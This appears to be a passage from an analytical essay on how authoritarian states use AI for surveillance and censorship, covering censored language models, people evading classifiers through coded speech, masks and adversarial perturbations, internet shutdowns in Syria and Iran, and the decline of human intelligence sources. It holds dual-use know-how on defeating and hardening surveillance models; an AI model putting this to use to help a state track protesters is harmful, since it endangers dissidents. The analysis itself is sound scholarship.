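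The censored information often seems to remain in the model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge* found that simply asking a model to judge its own answers worked very well for detecting false ones. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature associated with Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and describes a test of its effect on answers to 30 sensitive questions. If engineers could reliably turn down such a feature, they could get franker answers without training a new model.

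The obstacle may be political rather than technical. Someone has to request a model that gives candid answers about the Tiananmen massacre, and someone else has to approve the request. A central security agency could probably get such a model easily. A county police chief may prefer the censored one, because nobody will punish him for a question it didn't answer.

In a crisis, human censors can read the first unfamiliar posts, label them and update the model or its instructions. Law expects new protest slogans could overwhelm the system if money for human moderators ran short. The risk to the regime depends on how long the update takes. A delay of hours might be enough for a crowd to gather, but censors can collect plenty of examples of a slogan that stays in use for a week.

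Even with these remedies, the state wouldn't know how many silent people in Town A would join a protest. Secret polls might help if respondents trusted them. Another approach is to censor less. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Chinese censors often left even harsh criticism of the government online while removing posts that could help people organise, which let officials keep reading complaints. AI could undermine that compromise. Developers have more to fear from allowing a forbidden answer than from refusing a harmless one, and Liu and colleagues found that the developers' models refuse some criticism that carries little risk of protest. If the software that deletes posts also removes such criticism, the state will lose complaints that its human censors used to leave up.

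## How people change their behaviour to avoid detection

Some people respond to surveillance by saying nothing. Others keep talking, but work out what the software detects and avoid it. People have more reason to do this when the detector never changes, because a precaution that works once will keep working.

### How a good rule loses its value

Suppose the police in the invented province learn from past arrests that organisers tend to belong to private chat groups with members in several towns. Of the 100 organisers, 90 belong to such a group, and so do 1 percent of everyone else. The police flag every member. People find out, and 80 of the 90 organisers leave their groups. The other members stay because they joined to talk about things like football or sick parents.

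| | Before word gets around | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers flagged, of 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Other people flagged | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Total alerts | 10,089 | 10,009 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The rule used to catch 90 percent of organisers and now catches only 10 percent. The total number of alerts has fallen by less than 1 percent, so a commander who watches only that number would not notice the change.

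*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game. One player publishes a rule for sorting people. The other can then change his data from *x* to *y*, and does so if the cost, *c*(*x*, *y*), is less than a better result is worth to him. For example, a school might favour applicants with many books at home, because children from such homes tend to do well. Parents who learn of the rule can then buy books that nobody reads.

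A ministry would try to keep its rule for flagging people secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is enough, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the results. Organisers could infer the rule by sharing which of their friends the police had visited.

A better defence is to rely on signals that are hard to change. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how they used their phones, and some could earn up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, say, high earners. When participants knew the classification rule, standard methods lost an average of 23 percent of their predictive performance, while a method that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to fake lost about 8 percent. Participants found it easier to change the calls and texts they sent than the ones they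 received.

The experiment shows that a detector can remain effective after people learn how it works, if evading it is inconvenient and the reward is small. But an organiser who faces prison will put up with much more inconvenience than someone hoping to win 1,000 shillings.

### Retraining on people who respond

The police can also retrain the model as behaviour changes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that alter what they predict, a category that includes strategic classification. It examines when repeated retraining settles on a model that fits the behaviour it causes.

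A simplified version of one of their examples shows how the outcome depends on the strength of people's reactions. Let *θ* be the weight that the model gives to chat-group membership, *μ* the weight it would deserve if nobody evaded, and *k* the strength of people's response. After each round of evasion, retraining sets the weight to:

*μ* − *kθ* (or zero, if that is negative)

If *μ* is 0.4 and *k* is 0.5, the weight goes from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25, and settles near 0.27, two-thirds of its starting value. If *k* is 1.2, the weight alternates between 0.4 and zero forever. The police drop the signal, organisers return to their chat groups, the police start using it again, and the organisers leave. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if a small change in the model has a limited effect on behaviour and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise,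 it may never settle.

Retraining also requires examples of what organisers do now. If the police use only data on organisers whom the old rule flagged, every organiser in the new data will belong to a chat group, and the rule will look as accurate as before. To correct it, they need cases found another way, such as through an informant.

### Small changes that make a model err

Someone can also fool a model without giving up the behaviour it looks for. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to increase a model's error. For a model *f*, an input *x* with the correct label *y*, and a loss ℓ that measures how wrong the model's answer is, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that solves:

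maximise ℓ(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

The limit *ε* keeps the change small. In a digital photograph, the change can be too small for a person to see. An image contains many pixel values, and tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the model's score if they push it in the same direction.

Changes that fool one model often transfer, meaning they also fool models the attacker has never used. One reason is that models trained on similar data tend to rely on similar features, which also helps explain why they make the same ordinary mistakes.

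Results are weaker outside the laboratory. A researcher can set every pixel in an image file, but a person walking past a camera cannot. Distance, lighting, movement and image compression can erase subtle changes. Changes that survive usually have to be large enough for people to see, and a police officer may find them odd. People also seldom know which model or threshold the police use, and may learn that a disguise has failed only when officers stop them.

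### Masks and face recognition

People can cover their faces without knowing anything about the software. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention Hong Kong protesters who used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and Russian activists who tried confusing make-up patterns. Masks are the best measured of these methods, because the pandemic made them a problem for border officials too.

In July 2020 NIST published tests of face recognition software developed before the pandemic, using photographs to which it had digitally added masks. Biometric Update reports that the lowest rate of failed matches was about 0.3 percent for uncovered faces and about 5 percent for masked ones. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed to match 20 to 50 percent of masked faces. False matches stayed level or fell slightly, so the masks mainly helped people go unrecognised.

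Developers adapted within months. By December 2020, some of 65 newly submitted algorithms were much more accurate on masked faces, although failure rates remained higher than for uncovered ones. NIST also found that when both photographs showed masked faces, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches as when the face in the stored photograph was uncovered. Police who tried to match a masked marcher across two photographs could therefore pursue the wrong person.

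Face recognition has kept improving since then. Biometric Update reported in March 2026 that even the algorithm ranked 112th in a NIST test on border photographs missed only 1.08 percent of true matches. That test did not assess masked faces, but the gains in 2020 suggest that a surgical mask now offers less protection than it did before the pandemic. Police in China traced some participants in the 2022 protests even though they had covered their faces.

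### Coded speech

In Google Maps reviews, some Chinese-speaking customers have described restaurant food as "newspaper eat", which in Chinese sounds like "not tasty" said quickly. Disguises like this can hide a complaint from the owner, a translation program or a moderator. Wan, Li and Huang (2026) collected 900 reviews that use them in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*.

Older language models missed many such disguises. Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, tested seven models on 500 posts from the Chinese platform RedNote, half of them insults hidden behind similar-sounding words. One post literally read "This building is sheltered from the wind" but sounded like a remark that some idiot had gone crazy. The best detection rate was 59 percent, and GPT-4o caught 44 percent. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced its rate to 37 percent, because it explained the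 innocent meaning. Supplying the pronunciation raised the rate to 50 percent.

In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues tested newer models on 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky and 800 of the Chinese reviews. They also tested each model with a description of 11 general ways to disguise a meaning. The table shows the share of coded phrases each model found.

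| Model | English, no description | English, with description | Chinese, no description | Chinese, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 62% | 12% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | 66% | 36% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 53% | 59% | 9% | 24% |

The description helped every model, but it also made some of them flag more innocent phrases. For GPT-5.4, the share of flagged English phrases that were coded fell from 79 to 71 percent.

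The Chinese figures are probably low in large part because Firoozfar and colleagues did not adapt their instructions to Chinese. In the test by Wan and colleagues, the older DeepSeek-V3.2 identified 79 percent of coded reviews when given a definition and examples of the tricks. Identifying coded reviews is easier than finding the exact phrases, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A censor can therefore make up for some missing training examples by explaining the trick to the model.

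Language models also handle unfamiliar disguises better than word lists do. Even without the description, the three models correctly sorted 79 to 82 percent of the English posts into coded and uncoded. Two methods based on counting words or letter sequences got 68 percent right when the test posts came from different search terms than the training posts. *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (Ze, Hu and Prodani, 2025) reports a test on Weibo posts from 2012, in which a language model ranked a censored post above an uncensored one 94 percent of the time. A method that considered only the most suspicious word in each post did so 77 percent of the time. However, a method that combined the scores of all the words slightly outperformed that language model on a measure based on yes-or-no decisions.

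Disguising a message can also make it harder for its intended readers to understand. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) made 700 disguised versions of 20 false claims about Covid and asked models both to flag them and to recover the original words. GPT-4o-mini missed half of the claims at about 2.7 code words per sentence, but failed to recover half of the disguised words at fewer than one. For four of the seven kinds of disguise, the meaning was lost before detection failed. The study used models in place of human readers, and friends who share a private joke can understand far more. But an organiser who wants thousands of strangers to turn up in a square can't rely on private jokes, and if few of them understand her message, the censors have succeeded even if they miss it.

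In November 2022, protesters in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper, which carried no forbidden words for a filter to find. Onlookers still understood the message because they knew what people were angry about. Law takes the protests as evidence that the government can be slow to respond to unprecedented forms of dissent, and argues that AI cannot censor ideas it has never read. The blank paper did give protesters time before the censors adapted, but the claim about AI is too strong, because software can detect a crowd without recognising its symbol.

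### When avoidance attracts attention

Several sensors are harder to evade than one. Suppose a face camera, a phone tracker and a message scanner each miss 30 percent of organisers who try to hide. If their misses are independent and the police act on any alert, fewer than 3 percent of those organisers escape all three. But if each sensor wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, together they wrongly flag about 3 percent. The misses are also unlikely to be fully independent, because leaving a phone at home defeats both the tracker and the scanner.

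Surveillance systems can also check records of past behaviour. Cao and colleagues found that the main strength of a commercial Chinese censorship system was profiling users and categorising information on a large scale, rather than reproducing human censors' decisions. Such a system may examine an innocent-looking phrase more closely if its writer already has a suspicious profile.

Trying to avoid surveillance can itself trigger an alert. Xinjiang's IJOP, for example, flagged phones that had gone "off-grid". Censorship systems that China exports use AI to flag unusual users or traffic patterns for human analysts to review, according to leaked material described by Law.

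Alerts triggered by a privacy habit, such as switching off a phone, become less useful as the habit becomes more common. If 90 of 100 organisers switch off their phones during a meeting, and so do 2 percent of a million other people, fewer than one in 200 of the switched-off phones belongs to an organiser. The police could look instead for phones that were off during three separate meetings. If people switched off their phones at random, that would leave about 73 organisers and eight others. But some people turn their phones off every evening, so the list would include many more people who had nothing to do with the meetings.

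Most people make no effort to hide. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 Chinese-language reviews of American restaurants and found coded language in only 19, or 0.35 percent. People who fear the police may use it more often than restaurant reviewers do. Still, a government can learn a great deal about ordinary life from people who take no precautions. Those people's data is less helpful for finding organisers, who make up 0.01 percent of the invented province, so all of them could be evading detection even if 99.65 percent of the population were not.

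### Deceiving a person instead

A human informant could notice things that no sensor was set up to record. He could ask a talkative colleague why she had suddenly gone quiet, and he might be at the dinner where friends invented a code word. A model may flag a message as odd, but a person usually has to ask what it means.

Informants' discoveries spread slowly, through handlers and written reports, and much of what they learned never reached informants in other towns. A ministry with a shared model can add a new code word and search every city's messages for it the same day, including messages sent months earlier. But someone who gets past the software at one checkpoint will probably get past it at all of them, whereas a person who had deceived one informant still had to deceive the next, who might know her better.

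## Internet shutdowns that cut off the state's own view

When a government shuts down the internet, protesters cannot use it to choose a meeting place, warn each other about the police or send videos abroad. But the police were reading that traffic too, so they lose the messages, locations and app activity that their models use. An organiser who leaves her phone at home causes much the same gap in the records, but only for one person.

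The state's gains from a shutdown may not last. *Can Cellphone Shutdowns Stop Terrorist Violence?* compares the dates of terrorist attacks in Pakistan from 2012 to 2017 with the dates of government cellphone network shutdowns. Attacks fell on shutdown days and rose the day after, which suggests that some attackers waited. A protest may be harder to postpone, because people who stay home on the day of a march may find no crowd to join the next evening.

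### Which sources go dark

What the police lose depends on what the government switches off. The table shows what should happen to each source as a shutdown becomes more severe, assuming the police keep their own servers inside the country.

| Source | Foreign links cut | Mobile data also off | Domestic network and phone service also off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on foreign social media | Mostly lost | Mostly lost | Lost |
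| Activity on domestic apps | Kept | Lost from phones | Lost |
| Phone-mast records | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Cameras that use mobile data | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Cameras on a separate police cable | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Officers' phone apps | Kept | Lost unless exempt | Lost |

A phone keeps registering with nearby masts even when its data connection is off, so the operator can still tell the police roughly who was in a square. If the government turns off the masts as well, that record stops. An app like the one police used with IJOP in Xinjiang would also stop working unless officers had a network of their own.

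Cameras that store video locally keep recording during a shutdown, so investigators can search the footage later, as they did in Belarus. But the police can't recover messages that the shutdown kept people from sending.

### Internet access and killing in Syria

The best evidence that losing online surveillance changes how a state uses force comes from Syria's civil war. In *Information Control & State Repression*, Anita Gohdes (2014) used a database of 191,369 documented killings between March 2011 and April 2014, and sorted about 60,000 records into two groups with the help of machine learning. Targeted killings were meant to eliminate particular people or groups, and their records mentioned details such as arrest, torture, execution or tied hands. Untargeted killings spread general terror, and their records mentioned details such as shelling, bombing or a child victim.

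She then compared Syria's provinces from June 2013 to April 2014, grading internet access in each as full, frequent, sporadic or absent. About one killing in four was targeted where people had full access, compared with fewer than one in ten where they had none.

Gohdes attributes the difference to what the government could learn online. The Syrian state used commercial spyware and detained people to get their Facebook and Twitter passwords, which helped it identify particular opponents. When it lacked that information, forces that still wanted to crush a rebellious district were more likely to attack everyone in it. *Repression Technology* (Gohdes 2020) argues that online surveillance helps most in areas the regime does not fully control. A 2024 CPH Tech Policy Brief summarising her book adds that such surveillance mattered less where the regime had people on the ground to gather intelligence.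 This fits her explanation, because a government with informants in a town has less need to read the town's messages.

The early figures are shares, however, and the share of targeted killings can fall even if the state finds just as many of its opponents. Suppose 25 of 100 killings in a province are targeted. If shelling triples the other 75 to 225, the same 25 make up only 10 percent of the total. A drop in the number of targeted killings, as well as their share, would be stronger evidence that the state had lost track of its targets.

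Other explanations could account for at least part of the pattern:

- **A planned offensive.** An army may cut communications because it is about to attack. Gohdes (2015), in *Pulling the plug*, found that significantly more killings occurred during blackouts, especially where government forces were fighting armed groups. She argued that the cuts were a military tactic to stop rebels from coordinating. In that case, a single decision could cause both the shutdown and the shelling.
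- **Control of territory.** Soldiers can arrest a named person only where they can reach him. In a rebel-held town they may only be able to shell, and the internet there may be off because of the fighting.
- **Concealment.** A government may cut the internet to hide killings it has already planned.

To test whether the Syrian blackouts were meant to hide atrocities, Gohdes estimated how many deaths had gone unrecorded. Her method, multiple systems estimation, compares separate lists of the dead. In the simplest version, if one group lists 100 people, another lists 80, and 40 names appear on both, the estimated total is 100 × 80 / 40, or 200. The two lists name 140 different people, so about 60 deaths are missing from both. She found no support for the concealment explanation. The Wilson Quarterly's *War in the age of the smartphone* reports another of her reasons, that fighting had already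 increased the day before the blackouts began.

That result doesn't hold in every country. Gohdes concluded that Iran's shutdown in November 2019 accompanied mass repression and was meant to cover up violence by the security forces. Her worldwide comparison found more state repression during national internet disruptions, but it can't show which motive was behind each one.

Her explanation that the regime lost surveillance is plausible, particularly because the effect depended on how much other intelligence the regime had. But nobody assigned internet access to Syrian provinces at random, and a military offensive could produce much of the same pattern.

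### Iran's blackout of January 2026

In late December 2025, protests broke out in Tehran as Iran's currency collapsed, and they spread quickly. The authorities at first disrupted the internet only in certain places. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) combines public monitoring data with traffic records from an international carrier. It describes outages from 29 December in commercial, administrative and protest-prone areas, while places nearby stayed partly online.

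On 8 January the protests grew sharply and the authorities cut off internet access across the whole country. Traffic began to drop at 16:30 UTC and had almost stopped by 18:45.

Networks announce to one another which internet addresses they can deliver traffic to. In 2019 Iran withdrew many of these announcements, so the rest of the world had no route to those addresses. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, found that the share of Iranian address blocks visible abroad fell from 85 to 55 percent that year. In the 2026 shutdown the share stayed near normal, because the company that runs Iran's main international gateway kept announcing the routes and discarded the traffic that arrived. Because the filtering happens at one central point, the company can also let chosen traffic through.

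Iran had used still finer controls in June 2025, during its 12-day war with Israel. *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown* (Anonymous, Niere and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of 9,000 websites that the team happened to be running from a rented server in Iran at the time. Censors normally blocked about 15 percent of the sites. Shortly before the full shutdown, they blocked all 9,000 over QUIC, a newer method of carrying web traffic, and 97 percent over one method of looking up web addresses. They blocked fewer than 20 percent over the older web protocols.

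The team concluded that the censors had blocked traffic selectively rather than imposing a total blackout. Throughout the shutdown, Iranians could still reach the programming site GitHub, and the domestic network kept running. But the blocking still made the team's server unreachable from abroad for a week.

The first days of the January 2026 shutdown were much cruder. Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026) reports that the authorities shut down the domestic network, mobile phones, landlines and even the privileged SIM cards that normally bypass censorship. The domestic network, officially the National Information Network, hosts Iranian websites, banking and apps. According to *Iran's Digital Surveillance Machine Is Almost Complete*, the state built it to monitor Iranians constantly, and government websites went offline with it in January.

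Observers disagree about whether the authorities switched off the domestic network or it broke. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Iran's Desperate Battle for Digital Control* treats the failure of online banking and messaging as proof that the network is incomplete. CircleID's *The Sovereignty Paradox* points to one-time passwords that relied on foreign text-message gateways, and reports that pharmacies could not verify prescriptions. Filterwatch describes a deliberate cut, which would better explain the dead landlines, since a local call needs no foreign server. Both accounts could be right, because services with hidden foreign dependencies would probably have failed even if the authorities had left the domestic network on.

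Estimates of the death toll differ widely. JURIST's *Iran internet blackout enters fifth day* (2026) reports that human rights groups had counted dozens of dead by that day. Freedom House later wrote that thousands had died. JURIST also cites Rebecca White, a researcher at Amnesty International, who accused the government of intentionally masking grave abuses. If that was the motive for the blackout, the authorities may have thought it worth losing some surveillance.

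Access returned in stages. A brief recovery on 18 January soon faded, and a larger one followed about a week later, when traffic was still only about a quarter of its earlier level. The authorities allowed selected services, including Google search, Gmail, ChatGPT and GitHub, but people needed special tools to reach Instagram, Telegram and YouTube. Published end dates for the shutdown range from 18 January to 1 February, largely because analysts disagree about how much access had to return before it counted as over.

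### The wartime shutdown

On 28 February, as the United States and Israel began military operations against Iran, the authorities shut down the internet again. Within a day, connectivity had fallen to about 1 percent of its usual level. *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) says this shutdown lasted 88 days. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 86 days, from 1 March to 26 May.

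Researchers sent test messages from servers in five cities to every announced block of Iranian addresses. In April, about 97 percent of the blocks did not answer. The share that answered rose abruptly from about 2 percent to 10.5 percent on 26 May, which suggests a single central decision to restore access. The researchers tested only one address per block, and many machines never answer such messages even in normal times, so the figures are more reliable for detecting changes than for measuring total access.

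Simple counts of visible computers would have misled anyone following events. After each shutdown, the number of Iranian machines that seemed to be online rose to about 3.6 times its earlier level, but most of those machines did not exist. A device at Iran's gateway was sending empty replies in their place.

Some of the machines that really stayed reachable belonged to the largest mobile operator's core network, the state backbone and the gateway company. So parts of the system a government would need to run phones and record their locations were still working. But Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka could not observe the domestic network from outside, and a working mobile core doesn't show that police were receiving data from it.

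By early June millions of people were reconnecting. After growing protests over the restrictions, President Masoud Pezeshkian had set up a new body to manage the internet, and its first action was to restore prewar access. People still needed a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's destination from the censor, to reach much of the global internet. At the end of June, *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reported that connections had become slower and that Instagram and TikTok were hard to reach even with VPNs. On 1 December, *Iran's Internet* (Novak, 2026), written for an opposition outlet, described access as still restricted and increasingly expensive, with a lucrative black market in VPNs. Lawmakers have also received a draft bill that would tighten censorship and limit access further, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet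 With New Bill*.

### What shutdowns cost

According to the Wikipedia article *2026 Internet blackout in Iran*, Iran's communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, put the daily economic loss at $35.7 million. The article also reports that online sales fell by 80 percent. The German broadcaster DW carried an estimate that online businesses lost between 50 and 90 percent of their revenue.

At the minister's rate, 86 days of wartime shutdown would have cost about $3.1 billion. That is only a rough guide, because some firms would have lost the same sales to wartime disruption anyway.

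In January, Prakash (2026) predicted in *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* that the expense would eventually force the government to restore services, at least in part. The government did restore them, but the wartime shutdown shows that a state can bear the cost for nearly three months if it feels threatened enough. The expense therefore does not reliably deter a regime from cutting off its own sources of data.

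### What the security services lost

The documented losses in Iran fell on banks, businesses, government websites and the public. *Inside Iran's Internet Shutdown During Nationwide Protests* reports that state news agencies also lost internet access at the start of the shutdown. None of this shows that police lost track of a suspect or that intelligence officers lost access to surveillance data.

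The security services very likely lost some information, because people who cannot post or send messages leave no posts or messages to read. How much this mattered is uncertain. Officers may have had their own network, and they could see a crowd from the street without social media.

Russian authorities repeatedly cut mobile internet in 2025 and 2026, and Kazakhstan's government cut internet access nationwide during the unrest of January 2022. Cameras and police apps that depended on those networks should have failed. But here too, the evidence comes mainly from how the equipment works, rather than from records of what security officers could no longer see.

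Some shutdowns may also protect surveillance equipment. The Iranian government justified the June 2025 restrictions as a defence against Israeli cyberattacks. This justification has some basis, because hackers have broken into Tehran's street cameras, but cutting foreign links also helps hide what the police are doing.

### Approved users and a domestic internet

A government may try to avoid the trade-off by disconnecting citizens but not itself. Iran does this with "white SIM cards", whose holders usually keep access to the global internet when other people lose it. New Lines Magazine's *Iran's Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* lists journalists, academics, lawyers, doctors, traders and some government employees among those eligible. Prakash reports that Iranian leaders kept using X and Telegram while the public was offline.

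In mid-January, a pilot programme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce offered international internet access to applicants who proved their identity in person, registered a fixed internet address and signed a pledge not to misuse the connection. Aceto and colleagues point out that such rules build surveillance into access. They could give the police a detailed record of each approved user.

But most of those users are people the state already trusts. The organiser who borrowed a car and left her phone at home would not apply. An approved-user list keeps officials in touch with the outside world, but it can't replace the messages of millions of people who are offline.

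The list also became less selective. People sold white SIM cards on the black market, and mobile operators later sold temporary packages with similar access to anyone who could pay. Approval was then weaker evidence of a user's loyalty, although the operator might still know who had bought the package.

A domestic network could solve more of the problem by keeping ordinary people on apps that the police can read, but only if people are willing to talk there. DW reports that many Iranians distrust government-backed messaging apps because they fear the security services monitor them. Those apps may still reveal who knows whom and where people are, but users who expect the police to read their messages are unlikely to discuss a protest there.

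Some Iranians also tried to get around the system with Starlink, a satellite internet service that is illegal in Iran. The authorities reportedly jammed its signals with military equipment and began searching Tehran homes for its dishes. According to Prakash, the jammers also weakened mobile phone signals, so they could have interfered with records the police wanted to keep.

The regime outlasted both shutdowns, and after the first days the exemptions worked fairly well for official communication. They worked less well as a substitute for watching the public. To keep watching the public in a crisis, a government has to leave the domestic network running while crowds are growing. Protesters can use that network too, and Iran's authorities turned it off on 8 January.

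## Reliance on technical intelligence and the loss of human sources

A government that has cut off the network can still learn what a crowd is planning if it has a human source, a person who reports to the security services from inside a group or place. But human sources take years to cultivate. Technical intelligence, the information from cameras, intercepts, sensors and databases, is much easier to expand, so a government may come to rely on it and let its human sources lapse.

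### What a person can find out

Stansfield Turner, then head of the CIA, said in *Statement by Admiral Stansfield Turner, Director of Central Intelligence, Concerning Personnel Reductions* (1977) that only human collectors can uncover people's motives, intentions, thoughts and plans. His claim is too strong today, because people put many of their plans in messages that a language model can read.

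People under surveillance still say some things only in person. Suppose an organiser leaves her phone at home and tells six friends over dinner when a protest will start. A camera outside records seven people arriving. An informant at the table hears the plan, and he can judge whether she means it and ask who else will join the protest. He may also notice that her closest friend, who always comes to these dinners, is absent this time.

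Roni Numa, a retired Israeli general, is investigating how the army handled a Hamas invasion plan it had held for years. According to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), he was shocked to find that some units had believed speech-to-text software could replace people who understood Arabic and its culture. Language models have improved greatly since 2023 and can now both transcribe and explain an idiom, but a transcript covers only what people said near a microphone.

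### How a network of sources shrinks

Suppose the police in the invented province have 1,000 informants and lose 15 percent of them every year, as people move away, fall out with their friends or stop answering calls. The police need 150 recruits a year to keep the network the same size. If the ministry shifts money to cameras and the police can recruit only 50 people a year, the network shrinks to about 630 in five years. If the ministry then restores the money and recruitment returns to 150 a year, the police have only about 835 informants after another five years.

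Even that figure makes the situation look better than it is, because new informants seldom know as much as the ones they replace. When an experienced recruiter retires, the police also lose his sense of which informants exaggerate. A commander may not notice these losses for years, because the number of camera reports keeps rising.

The CIA's cuts of 1977 are the best-known case of a service reducing the staff who run human sources. Time's *Shaping Tomorrow's CIA* reports that when Turner took over in March, he found proposals to eliminate some 1,500 positions over five or six years. He chose instead to cut 820 over two years from the Directorate of Operations, the clandestine branch. The directorate had about 4,500 staff, so the cut was roughly 18 percent. On 31 October, 212 employees received a photocopied memo telling them they had lost their jobs. A press report from the time, *CIA Begins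 a Purge of 'Spy' Division*, put the number of notices at 198.

The Naval Intelligence Professionals obituary *Taps Adm Stansfield Turner, USN Ret* (2018) describes the reorganisation as a shift from human intelligence to alternatives such as intercepted communications. Turner said it was meant to correct overstaffing. He told a Senate committee that there would be "no meaningful reduction in overseas strength or activities", and that nearly 70 percent of the people losing their jobs so far could draw a pension immediately. He wrote that new technology complemented human collectors rather than replacing them.

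Turner's critics thought he was wrecking the service. The press report quotes a source who said that many of the people dismissed had been rated in the top 5 percent. In his newspaper column *Halloween Massacre*, Hempstone accused Turner of shattering the directorate's morale, which the Kremlin had failed to do in 30 years. Turner conceded that morale had suffered in the short term and that he was dismissing some very capable people, because earlier cuts had removed most of the weak ones.

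There is therefore good evidence that the cuts damaged morale, but not that they damaged intelligence. Cutting 18 percent of positions doesn't necessarily lose 18 percent of sources, especially if the cuts fall on managers at headquarters. The CIA keeps the number of its agents abroad secret, so outsiders can't check Turner's assurance. The directorate had also been shrinking since the Vietnam War, so it is hard to blame any later gap on Turner alone.

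### Israel's sources in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, thousands of attackers led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, broke through the border into Israel. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel had relied on a fortified border barrier, sensors and intercepted communications to warn it of an attack.

People, not models, decided what the warnings meant, so this was not a failure of AI-dependent control. Gaza was also hostile territory rather than a city under Israel's own police. Still, few failures of a state with such advanced surveillance are as well documented. Most of the evidence comes from the army's and the Shin Bet's investigations of themselves, and both the army and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had reasons to shift blame. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reports that Israel was still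 waiting for a state commission of inquiry three years after the attack.

Israel lost many of its human sources for reasons that had little to do with technology. After it withdrew from Gaza in 2005, most Gazan labourers stopped crossing into Israel, where recruiters could meet them, according to Yeshiva World News' *How Gaza Went Dark*, which summarises a report by the Israeli outlet Ynet. Hamas also hunted down collaborators. After an unknown party killed Mazen Fuqah, who had directed attacks in the West Bank from Gaza, in 2017, Hamas suspected a ring of informers and ordered many executions, which frightened others out of helping Israel, Israel National News reports. In 2018 Hamas uncovered an Israeli operation in Khan Younis, and the exposure badly damaged what remained of Israel's network of informers.

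The Shin Bet also weakened its own position. Veteran officials told Ynet that its last two chiefs, who both came from elite operational units, had neglected the slow work of building relationships with sources. About a decade ago, the service also kept two other Israeli agencies from running agents in Gaza because it feared they would interfere with its work.

Shin Bet's *Communiqué à la presse* (2025), a French translation of the service's published findings, says the service later recruited a significant number of new sources but struggled to make full use of them because its officers could seldom work inside Gaza. Israel National News, citing the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, reported that Shin Bet had had no significant source in Hamas's leadership since 2005 and that all its agents were at lower levels.

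A police force in its own cities faces fewer obstacles to keeping human sources than Israel did in Gaza. Its officers can meet informants in a café, and no rival government executes the people who talk to them. It would lose its sources mainly through neglect, which a ministry can prevent more easily than Israel could prevent Hamas's purges.

### The warnings before the attack

Israeli intelligence had a good deal of information before the attack. The table shows some of it, with the interpretations that Israeli investigators later described.

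| What Israel had | How officials interpreted it |
|---|---|
| Hamas's plan for a large invasion, obtained in 2018 and again in 2022 | Unrealistic, so not a threat to prepare for |
| About 45 phone SIM cards that Hamas activated from 5 October | Similar to earlier activations that no attack had followed |
| Suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket units | Hamas was afraid that Israel would assassinate its leaders |
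| A silent border on Friday 6 October, after a summer of riots | A welcome calm |
| Human sources who described a normal routine | Confirmation that Hamas was not about to attack |

The SIM cards set off a warning at 3:03 am. After a specialised Shin Bet tool had picked up a series of signs, the service told the army and police that Hamas might be preparing an offensive, but did not say when or on what scale. Officers took some comfort because the number of cards, 45, was similar to the 38 during the autumn holidays of 2022 and the 37 during Ramadan in 2023. The Shin Bet sent a small team south in case of a raid or kidnapping.

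The comparison was reasonable if both earlier activations were false alarms. But PBS's *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7* reports that, according to an Israeli military official, Hamas had nearly launched the attack three times before and put it off. If either activation belonged to one of those attempts, officers had learned to ignore a real warning because the attack was postponed.

Human sources made matters worse that night. One lied to his Shin Bet handler, another didn't know about the preparations, and the others didn't answer or were never called, according to a report by the broadcaster Kan, carried by Israel National News. Hamas says it had planted double agents. Israel Hayom's *Hamas claims double agents deceived Shin Bet before Oct 7 attack* (2025) also recounts Hamas's earlier claim that it controlled an agent whom the Shin Bet was using to find rockets between 2016 and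 2018. Hamas has a motive to boast, so these claims are weaker evidence than the Shin Bet's admission that its sources had reported a normal routine.

Some of the best warnings came from junior staff. Lawfare describes a noncommissioned officer who wrote three warnings in six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on civilians and soldiers. Young women who watched the border for the army reported practice attacks on tanks and attempts to knock out cameras. Superiors largely ignored them. The women worked from surveillance images, which are technical intelligence, but they knew the ground well enough to see that something had changed.

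Their superiors didn't see the quiet Friday as a warning. A duty intelligence officer told the army's investigators that the calm had left nothing to put in the daily report, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. The investigators also found that Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit, had deliberately focused on senior Hamas leaders and didn't track lower-ranking commanders. It had no location data on the attackers' phones even after they entered Israel.

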